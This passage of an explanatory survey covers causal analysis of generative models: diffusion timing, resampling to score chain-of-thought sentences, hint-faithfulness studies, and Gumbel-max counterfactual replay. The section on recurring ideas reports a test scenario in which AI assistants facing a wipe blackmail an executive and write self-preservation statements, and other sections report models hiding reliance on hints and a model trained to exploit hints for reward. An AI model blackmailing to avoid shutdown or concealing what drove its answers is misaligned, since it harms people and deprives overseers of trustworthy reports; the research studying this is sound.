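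Wang and colleagues also disrupted the process directly. Replacing the whole video with random noise at one step lowered the score on a puzzle benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage, but the comparison is uneven because the first change erases everything generated so far and the second leaves all the other frames intact. The timing of the noise is more informative. The result was most sensitive to noise around steps 20 to 30, when the predicted videos had nearly settled on one solution, and less sensitive later. Wang and colleagues also averaged the model's internal activity over three different starting noises during only the first step, which raised the score to 0.716. The first step therefore affects which solution the model reaches, whether or not it involves a search.

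### Diffusion models that write text

In a diffusion language model, a feature can be settled while most of the text is still blank. If a model can write only two equally likely texts, which differ in 100 places, and it reveals positions in random order, the first of those places to appear determines the rest of the text. After the model has revealed 4.5% of the positions, the chance that none of the 100 has appeared is 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Li and colleagues use a case like this to show that the window shrinks as the number of differences grows. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, found that for one family of random texts of length d, the window's share of the noise range is proportional to about 1/d in models that fill in blanks and 1/√d in models that use continuous noise. An analyst may therefore need many closely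 spaced cuts to find the window.

Zhou and colleagues tested when the result is settled in LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks. They used guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between the model's scores with and without the prompt. They had the model continue the same partial text with and without guidance, and compared how often the results met a requirement such as including certain words. For prompts where guidance helped, they looked for the earliest step from which turning it off made little difference. That step was usually early, though it varied from prompt to prompt. On all 13 tasks, turning guidance off at each prompt's own step kept the success rate within the margin they had set, even with many tokens still blank. The result may still be unsettled at that step, since continuations with and without guidance could both succeed 60% of the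 time.

A model can also write its final answer before the reasoning that precedes it on the page. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded the step at which each token became permanently visible. When LLaDA-8B solved competition problems in a space of 512 tokens, the answer was typically in place after 23% of the steps and the middle token of the reasoning after 50%. The answer came first in 73.9% of responses. Most of the reasoning cannot have led to the answer if the model wrote it afterward, though a reader would naturally assume that it did. The pattern depends on the model and the number of tokens available. With 1,024 tokens, LLaDA-8B typically wrote only 2% of its reasoning after the answer, and another model, Dream-7B, wrote very little of its reasoning afterward at any length.

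Yeom and colleagues then tested whether the order affects accuracy. They gave the models 640 multiple-choice questions with a reserved place for the answer, and kept that place blank until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they held back one token of the reasoning for the same period:

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
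| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped both models, so the text written in the meantime probably improved the answer. The gain may be a different size in ordinary responses, because reserving a place for the answer made the models fill it in much earlier than they otherwise would. An answer may also have been settled before the step at which it appears. Resampling from earlier steps could show that the same answer was already almost certain while its place was still blank.

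## Finding which sentences of written reasoning changed the answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long passage of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Most of them write from left to right, so the reasoning is part of the input when they produce the answer. Reading the reasoning may not tell a person why the model gave that answer, even though it looks like an explanation: it is in ordinary language, works through the problem in order and ends in the answer.

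Some sentences of written reasoning may have had no effect on the answer, and the reasoning may omit something that did. An analyst can find sentences that had no effect by replacing them and checking whether the answer changes. To find omissions, the analyst adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Three measures of a sentence's importance

*Thought Anchors* measured the importance of individual sentences in 20 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model. The set included one right and one wrong solution to each of ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

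The simplest measure forces the model to answer early. After each sentence, a program interrupts the model, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the answer, repeating this 100 times. The sentence's importance is how much the distribution of answers changes between just before and just after it. Sentences that perform calculations scored highest on this measure. But suppose the model chooses a method in sentence 10 and gets the result in sentence 30. The forced answers change at sentence 30, so the measure rates that sentence as important even if the choice of method made the calculation almost certain to follow.

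Resampling avoids this problem because it lets the model finish its reasoning. *Thought Anchors* compared 100 rollouts that kept the sentence with 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place and continued from there. The difference between the two sets of answers is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers a of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where P(a) is the share of rollouts without the original sentence that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with it. The divergence is zero if the shares are the same. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

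The new sentence often means the same as the old one, which makes an important sentence look unimportant. The third measure therefore uses only replacements with a different meaning:

importance of S = D(answers after a replacement that differs in meaning from S ‖ answers after S).

Suppose that 90% of the rollouts with a sentence reach the right answer and the rest all reach the same wrong one. Of the 100 replacements for the sentence, 60 are paraphrases and also lead to the right answer 90% of the time. The other 40 have a different meaning and lead to it 30% of the time. Across all 100 replacements, 66% of rollouts reach the right answer, and the divergence is 0.21. For only the 40 with a different meaning, the divergence is 1.03.

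The program compares meanings using embedding vectors and counts a replacement as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. About half of all replacements count as different because 0.8 was the median similarity in the data. The estimate is unreliable if fewer than about ten replacements for a sentence count as different.

On this third measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. A second model showed the same pattern on the same problems. One likely reason is that a model that repeats a calculation usually gets the same result, while a new plan can lead to a different one. The finding may not hold for problems where the arithmetic is the main difficulty.

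*Thought Anchors* also measured how a sentence changes the probability that a particular later sentence, or one similar to it, appears. In a wrong solution to a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the model wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to decide later to go through each step again.

### How many bits does 66666 need?

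One of the problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in four bits, and its leading zero doesn't count.

*Thought Anchors* examined a solution in which the model first works toward a wrong answer, 20 bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model counts the digits and multiplies, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls steadily. The share rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. The model gets 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), and concludes in sentence 41 that the number has 19 bits. It then points out the conflict with 20 and repeats the conversion. In sentence 66, it suggests that leading zeros explain the difference.

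*Thought Anchors* lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. The two that proposed converting the number as a whole led to the right answer. The other three led to wrong answers, and two of them began by converting single digits to binary.

Forced answering misses the importance of sentence 13, which contains a plan but no new result. Someone reading the solution might miss it too. Sentence 66 gives the mathematical reason why 20 is wrong, but the model had already calculated 19 by then.

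### Cheaper measures

Resampling a solution of 144 sentences at every sentence takes about 14,400 rollouts. *Thought Anchors* therefore also tested two measures based on attention weights.

*Thought Anchors* uses the term "receiver heads" for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations. The attention a sentence received from them had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. Disabling 512 receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 attention heads, reduced its accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling 512 heads from the same layers that were mostly not receiver heads reduced it to 37%. Receiver heads therefore matter to the model's reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the sentences they attend to are the important ones.

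The other measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how much the token probabilities in each later sentence change. Because the text stays fixed, this measures only direct effects. In the 66666 solution, it linked the doubt about 20 bits in sentence 12 to the explanation in sentence 66. Its average rank correlation with resampling was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total. These correlations are low, although *Thought Anchors* takes them as support for both methods. A correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The two methods would often lead an analyst to choose different sentences as the most important.

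The links also differ from those a reader would see. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped how the steps in a text appear to build on one another and tested whether the attention-blocking scores could predict these links. For one model's solutions to competition problems, the scores did not predict the links significantly better than a rule that always picked the nearest earlier steps. Either the scores miss real dependencies, or the model doesn't depend on its earlier steps in the way the text suggests.

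Wei and colleagues delete each sentence in turn and measure the change in the log probability of every later sentence, which takes one forward pass per deletion. They compared this method with attention blocking on four models and five collections of problems. In 19 of the 20 combinations, deleting the sentences that their method ranked highest lowered the log probability of later text more than deleting those that attention blocking ranked highest. Part of this advantage arises because the method and the test both delete sentences. They also found that the models' reasoning depended heavily on the prompt at first, then less, and then more again in the second half. They suggest that the models return to the question to check their answers.

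### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues studied this in a test scenario where an AI assistant at a fictional company learns from emails that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts from every sentence.

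An idea's *resilience* is the number of times it comes back after removal. To measure it, a program resamples the reasoning from the sentence that expresses the idea, then searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If the match is close enough, the program resamples from that point and searches again. It stops when the idea no longer appears or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

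Macar and colleagues then calculated importance from only those rollouts in which the idea never returned:

importance of S = D(answers when neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles S ‖ answers after S).

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the least resilient and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance was also close to zero (about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. These results don't support the explanation that the model blackmailed the executive in order to survive, although a reader could easily conclude that from the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule it out either, because a model's internal activity can differ from what it writes.

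The result for plans is less secure, because discarding every rollout in which the blackmail plan returns leaves mainly rollouts that do not end in blackmail. A planning sentence will therefore score highly even if it had little influence. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because this selection would tend to raise it.

### Handwritten and on-policy replacements

In earlier experiments, researchers often inserted a handwritten sentence into a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with *on-policy replacement*, which uses a sentence the model could plausibly have written at that point. The analyst has the model generate many candidate sentences and keeps those with the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

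In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning elsewhere had effects close to zero on average. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the harmful behavior.

A language model's continuation depends only on the text so far, so a given sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it. The difference must come from which sentences the two methods choose. In one example, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" followed a remark about a passcode, and the model kept discussing access to the server room. In another, the on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative" came after the model had considered an unlikely way to interfere with the wipe, and the model then turned to a different plan. Handwritten edits can therefore understate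 the effect of a well-placed doubt on the outcome.

Macar and colleagues also classified what the models wrote immediately after each insertion, and repeated the test on mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
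|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones, but on-policy sentences changed the models' plans only slightly more often. In mathematics, the models ignored handwritten sentences least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context. Handwritten edits are also still useful because on-policy replacement can't test an idea that the model would never produce at that point.

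### Influence that the text never mentions

In the hint experiment described earlier, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still led the model toward the hinted answer. The effect usually built up over many sentences rather than coming from a single one. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

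They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for a mid-level computing job. They changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and used eight prompts to which the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. For each prompt and name, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated

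effect of a group = average of (share of yes answers after the sentence − share before it).

Grouping makes up for having only one rollout per sentence, because each average covers many texts. For one résumé, noting that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the share of yes answers by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered that share by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" answer 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

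Sentences that favored an interview tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man. The correlation was only 0.25, but its direction matched the bias that earlier research had found in such decisions. A separate regression attributed 77.5% of the name's effect, on average, to differences in which sentences appeared. The relation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This percentage is weaker evidence than the resampled effects, because a regression can also attribute part of the effect to sentences that merely announce a decision. Each sentence about the applicant's experience can look reasonable on its own, so the bias becomes visible only when an analyst compares many texts.

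### How often models mention a known influence

In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each of 498 questions appeared without a hint and with six different hints toward a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not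 consistently acknowledge hints more often.

The results depend heavily on who judges. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
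| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge model checked for signs that the answer depended on the professor's view. This difference probably explains much of the gap in the second row. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. These percentages are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a model's reasoning is complete.

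Many users see only the final response, not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the response for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the response in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning in 93% of cases but in none of its responses. The search is crude, because listed words such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons and the search can miss paraphrases. But the word list alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's.

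### Explanation or evidence

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The hint experiments support the claim that it isn't sufficient, since a reader can follow every step and still not learn what changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Any short text omits most of a model's computation but may still describe part of it correctly. They took reasoning that didn't mention a hint and replaced it with an ellipsis. In many of their tests, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

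They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning),

where p is the probability of the hinted answer, and the hinted reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three of the small models they tested, on all three collections of questions. This agrees with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found. When metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, so the reasoning was more of a justification for an answer the model already had.

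Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one response in a set of a given size mentioned the hint. For one model, the chance was close to 90% with 16 responses, which they take as a sign that single responses are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, and a user who receives one response would usually learn nothing about the hint. Extra responses made little difference for the small models when the hints were in metadata or visual markings.

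METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends treating the reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of its own thinking. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test in which models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the reasoning that it had used one. Similarly, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models mentioned hints in the form of equations, which they had to work out, far more often than hints that gave the answer.

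Most of the hints in the multiple-choice experiments can be used without any reasoning. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything about the professor, so low rates of acknowledgment in those experiments are weak evidence about tasks that take many written steps. An analyst can test whether a task needs written reasoning by making the model answer before it writes any. If the model reliably gives the same answer, the text is weak evidence of how it got there. If it can answer only after working through the problem in writing, the text contains at least some of the steps that led to the answer. The result can differ between models, because a more capable model may not need to write down steps that an earlier one had to.

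## Separating the effect of a change from the effect of chance

If someone changes one word of a prompt and runs a language model again, the answer will often be different. The new word may be the reason, but a second run of the old prompt might also have given a different answer. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that names blue as its favorite color and adds that it is the color of the sea. When the model starts again from the word "blue", it instead thanks the user for asking, even though the text up to that point is the same and only the random draws differ.

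Researchers who study causation distinguish an *intervention* from a *counterfactual*. An intervention shows what tends to happen after a change, so the analyst runs the new prompt many times with fresh random draws. A counterfactual is what one particular run would have produced after the change with the same random draws. Of the three questions described earlier, only the counterfactual one requires replayed noise. In the color example, replacing "blue" with "purple" and replaying the noise gives "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the form of the original sentence.

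### The Gumbel-max method

The Gumbel-max method is a way of sampling that makes replay simple. At each step, the program adds a separate random number to the log probability of every token and takes the token with the largest sum:

chosen token = the token i with the largest value of ln pᵢ + gᵢ.

Each gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution. To draw from it, the program takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u). With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so the method is statistically the same as ordinary sampling. The program can store the noise and add it to the new log probabilities after a change.

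Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and receive noise of 0.2 and 0.9. B wins, although A is more probable. The table shows what the same noise gives after a small change in the probabilities and after a large one:

| Probabilities of A and B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.311 | −0.016 | B |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | −0.231 | −0.150 | B |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.023 | −0.709 | A |

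With this noise, the model outputs A only if A's probability is above 0.668. With fresh noise, it would output A 65% of the time after the small change and 60% of the time without it. An analyst who made the change, reran the model with fresh noise and saw A might wrongly conclude that the change had turned B into A.

Storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise when they need it. Each state takes 16 integers in the software they used. Reusing only the original seed doesn't work if the analyst changes the twentieth token and continues from there, because the generator would start again with the noise from the first step.

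### Replaying stories and census records

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but loses her crew and family. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. When the model sampled with fresh noise, the story diverged after a few tokens. When it reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story later changed and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love.

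In that run, changing the name to Maeve changed the ending from sad to happy. With different noise, the same change might have had the opposite effect, so we can't conclude that the name Maeve tends to produce happy endings. Replacing "sea" with "blue" in the first sentence also led to a happy ending, while deleting "trusty" changed only the last few words.

They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions from real conversations, using Llama 3 8B and Ministral-8B. Across 4,000 altered answers, continuations with replayed noise were closer to the original text than continuations with fresh noise. They measured closeness by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

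To test for bias, Chatzi and colleagues had the models invent census records, then changed a person's sex or race and replayed the rest. In Llama's original records, men and women had the same median income. But most of the men had the same or lower income when replayed as women, and most of the women had the same or higher income when replayed as men. This happened both when the other details stayed fixed and when the model rewrote those that came after the person's sex, such as occupation.

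Fresh noise would also reveal such an average effect, but it would take more runs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show why in a comparison of two models' scores, R₁ and R₂:

variance of (R₁ − R₂) with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of R₁ and R₂ with shared noise.

If the scores tend to rise and fall together under shared noise, their difference varies less. For example, suppose a change raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.65. The variance of the difference is 0.4675 with separate noise and 0.0475 with shared noise, so the analyst needs about a tenth as many runs for the same precision. In tests on three benchmarks, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples.

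### Inferring the noise afterward

An analyst can also infer the noise behind text that already exists. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes a simple method of drawing noise repeatedly and keeping only the draws that produce the observed outcome. For a token with a probability of 0.001, this takes about 1,000 attempts for each draw kept.

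Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use a more direct procedure at each step of the text:

1. Draw the winning sum from the Gumbel distribution.
2. For every other token, draw a sum from the Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log probability, allowing only values below the winning sum.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its sum to get its noise.

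If B won in the earlier example and the winning sum is −0.016, B's noise is −0.016 + 0.916, or 0.9. A's sum must be lower. If it is −0.311, A's noise is 0.2. Many other values would also fit, so the analyst gets a range of counterfactuals rather than one. B wins again in 87.5% of the noise draws that fit when the probabilities of A and B change to 0.65 and 0.35, and in 50% when they change to 0.8 and 0.2.

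### Side effects of narrow edits

Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to test methods that alter a model's behavior. One method, MEMIT, edits a single fact by changing a small part of a model's weights. They used it on GPT2-XL to make two separate edits, changing the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome and that of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also tested methods that steered a model toward truthfulness or changed how it represented gender, and a version of LLaMA3-8b trained further to follow instructions.

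For each change, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the noise and used it to generate the text again with the altered model. An unaltered model would reproduce the text exactly, so any difference comes from the alteration.

MEMIT had the smallest side effects, with an edit distance of 10–15% of the text's length. This figure may come from large changes in a few texts, because one changed token can change everything after it. In a random sample of five continuations for each edit, four were unchanged. In the fifth continuation for the koala edit, a species' native range changed from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy.

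Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on 75 texts that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the edit, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edit fails, because some prompts already contained the word "Paris" and the noise came from texts in which the model had mentioned Paris. The edit also changed other details. In one text, the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre; after the edit, it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as unwanted, but a different founder is a natural consequence of moving the museum to Rome, so the change to the Mexican species is clearer evidence of a side effect.

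### Revising student writing

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) applies inferred noise to student-written text, to show students a better version of their own work. The method infers the noise with which a language model would have written the student's text, multiplies it by a factor β, and replays it as the model writes a version with a different score. The factor β controls how closely the new version follows the original.

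The tests of the method used Llama-3.1-8B on summaries by school students and essays by university students learning English. In the table, similarity is 1 for identical texts. Validity measures how well the intended scores agree with those from an automatic grader, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
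| Instructions only | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Instructions and noise | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Trained model | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Trained model and noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

The gain in validity comes from training the model on scored student work. Replaying the noise makes the result more similar to the original, but it reduces validity slightly for summaries and substantially for essays.

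Four people with experience teaching English each compared the full method with instructions alone on 50 summaries. They found the full method's version more similar to the student's text in 64 cases and less similar in 39, with 97 ties. They did not find that version significantly more useful overall.

These revisions are not strict counterfactuals. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that students plan and revise, whereas the method treats their text as if a model had written it token by token. The main tests also multiplied the noise by a factor β of only 0.1 or 0.05. Setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.1, so even an unchanged prompt might not reproduce the student's text.

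### When the two texts diverge

Each step replays the noise from the same step of the original run, so adding or dropping a word misaligns the noise with the text. Suppose the original text is "the old ship sailed" and the new one begins "the ship". The next word should be a verb, but the noise replayed at step 3 favored "ship", and the noise that favored "sailed" comes one step later. From then on, replay does little to keep the texts alike. A change of wording can have a similar effect even when the lengths match, because each new word alters the probabilities of later ones.

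The result still shows what the program would have written with the same noise, but the analyst can no longer compare the texts sentence by sentence. If the new text is longer than the old one, the methods of Ravfogel and colleagues and McNichols and colleagues use fresh noise for the extra steps, so the end of the text varies between repetitions.

*Waste Not, Want Not* (De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) addresses the shift in position with a sampler that keeps one set of noise values for the whole text, so a value that favors "sailed" remains available until the model uses the word. After each token, the sampler gives the winner a new value and raises the others, because a token that has just lost is more likely to have a low value. In the example with A and B, A's noise would rise from 0.2 to 1.57, but in a large vocabulary most adjustments are tiny. De Mijolla and colleagues proved that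 the method does not change the probability of any text. They designed it to make answers to reworded questions more consistent. An analyst can use it for replay only if the original run also used it.

### Reusing the starting noise of an image

This problem of position doesn't arise for images of a fixed size, because each noise value stays with the same place in the picture. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise is also the only source of chance. *Imagining Alternatives* (2025) generates pairs of three-dimensional medical images from the same starting noise with different prompts, such as "Subject has low lesion load" and "Subject has high lesion load", and treats them as the same subject in two conditions. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) starts from an existing image and runs the deterministic sampler backward to recover its starting noise. Essentially only one starting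 noise fits the image, whereas many noise values can fit the same text. The method then generates a new image from that noise with changed attributes.

Starting noise can have similar effects in different models. Georgiev and colleagues found that models trained separately on small photographs produced nearly indistinguishable images from the same seed.

A sampler that adds noise at every step has more draws to replay. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that changing the seed partway through generation had no visible effect on the images, but the test used only two seeds. In the horse experiment described earlier, new draws in the first part of the run could change the object. The results may differ because a detailed prompt leaves less for the later noise to affect. An analyst who stores and replays every draw doesn't need to know how much the later ones matter.

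### Different noise models, different counterfactuals

Gumbel-max is only one of many noise models that produce the same probabilities, and they can give different counterfactuals. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and outcome 2 occurs. A change would have made the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the program samples with a single draw along a line, as described earlier, the counterfactual depends on the order of the outcomes:

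| Noise model | Outcome after the change, given that outcome 2 occurred |
|---|---|
| Line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Always 3 |
| Line in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Always 4 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 in 77% of cases, 4 in 23% |

All three noise models give the same probabilities before and after the change, so no amount of data on the outcomes can show which model is right. The counterfactual is therefore *non-identifiable*.

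Oberst and Sontag reply that some of these answers are less reasonable than others. Under the first order, the result switches from 2 to 3 although the change left the probability of 2 as it was and made 3 less likely. They propose a condition, *counterfactual stability*, that rules this out. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual can be j only if the change multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's:

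p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ,

where p is the probability before the change and p′ the probability after it. Gumbel-max meets this condition because the noise stays the same, so j can overtake i only if its log probability rises by more. With just two possible tokens, stability determines the answer completely. In the earlier "cat purrs" example, every stable noise model therefore gives the same 44%.

With more than two outcomes, different stable noise models can give different answers. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that Gumbel-max is not the only stable noise model and that stability can permit implausible results. In their example, a treatment changes the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Stability allows that an untreated patient whose outcome was "better" would have had a bad outcome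 with treatment, even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse.

Haugh and Singal instead calculate the lowest and highest answers that any suitable noise model could give. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that this range may be too wide to be useful without further assumptions. In the example with four outcomes, the chance that outcome 2 would have remained could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) chooses the noise model that gives the most precise estimates of an effect. This is practical, but it doesn't show that the model is true.

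Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a result from the theory of choice. If a program adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's raw score and picks the token with the largest sum, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. This result narrows the options only for someone who already accepts that form of sampling, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent.

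The objection matters less for a language model than for a patient, because the sampler is a program and an analyst can look up how it works. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in the PyTorch library already implements Gumbel-max. If the program used it and stored the state of its random number generator, replay shows, without any assumption about the noise, what the run would have produced. If the program used the line method, the true counterfactual depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary. Chatzi and colleagues also tested that method and found that replay with it kept texts less similar than replay with Gumbel-max did, but more similar than fresh noise did. When the sampler is unknown or a person wrote the text, the analyst has to choose a noise model and can check how much the answer changes under another one.

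## Reading the model's internal activity from step to step

Replaying the noise can show that a prompt word changed the output, but not what happened inside the network. At every step, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token or image position. An analyst has to find out what these numbers represent before using them in an explanation.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a diffusion model's activity at step 10 contains information about the gender of the person in the finished picture. The analyst generates many pictures, saves the activity at step 10, labels the finished pictures, and trains the probe to predict the labels. The usual probe is linear:

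probabilities = softmax(W · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, and training sets W and b. Analysts keep probes this simple because a more flexible one could memorize the labels.

A probe can find only what the analyst trained it to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns its own list of concepts. It relies on the assumption that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. One common version has these two parts:

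encoder: z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

decoder: x̂ = W_dec · z + b.

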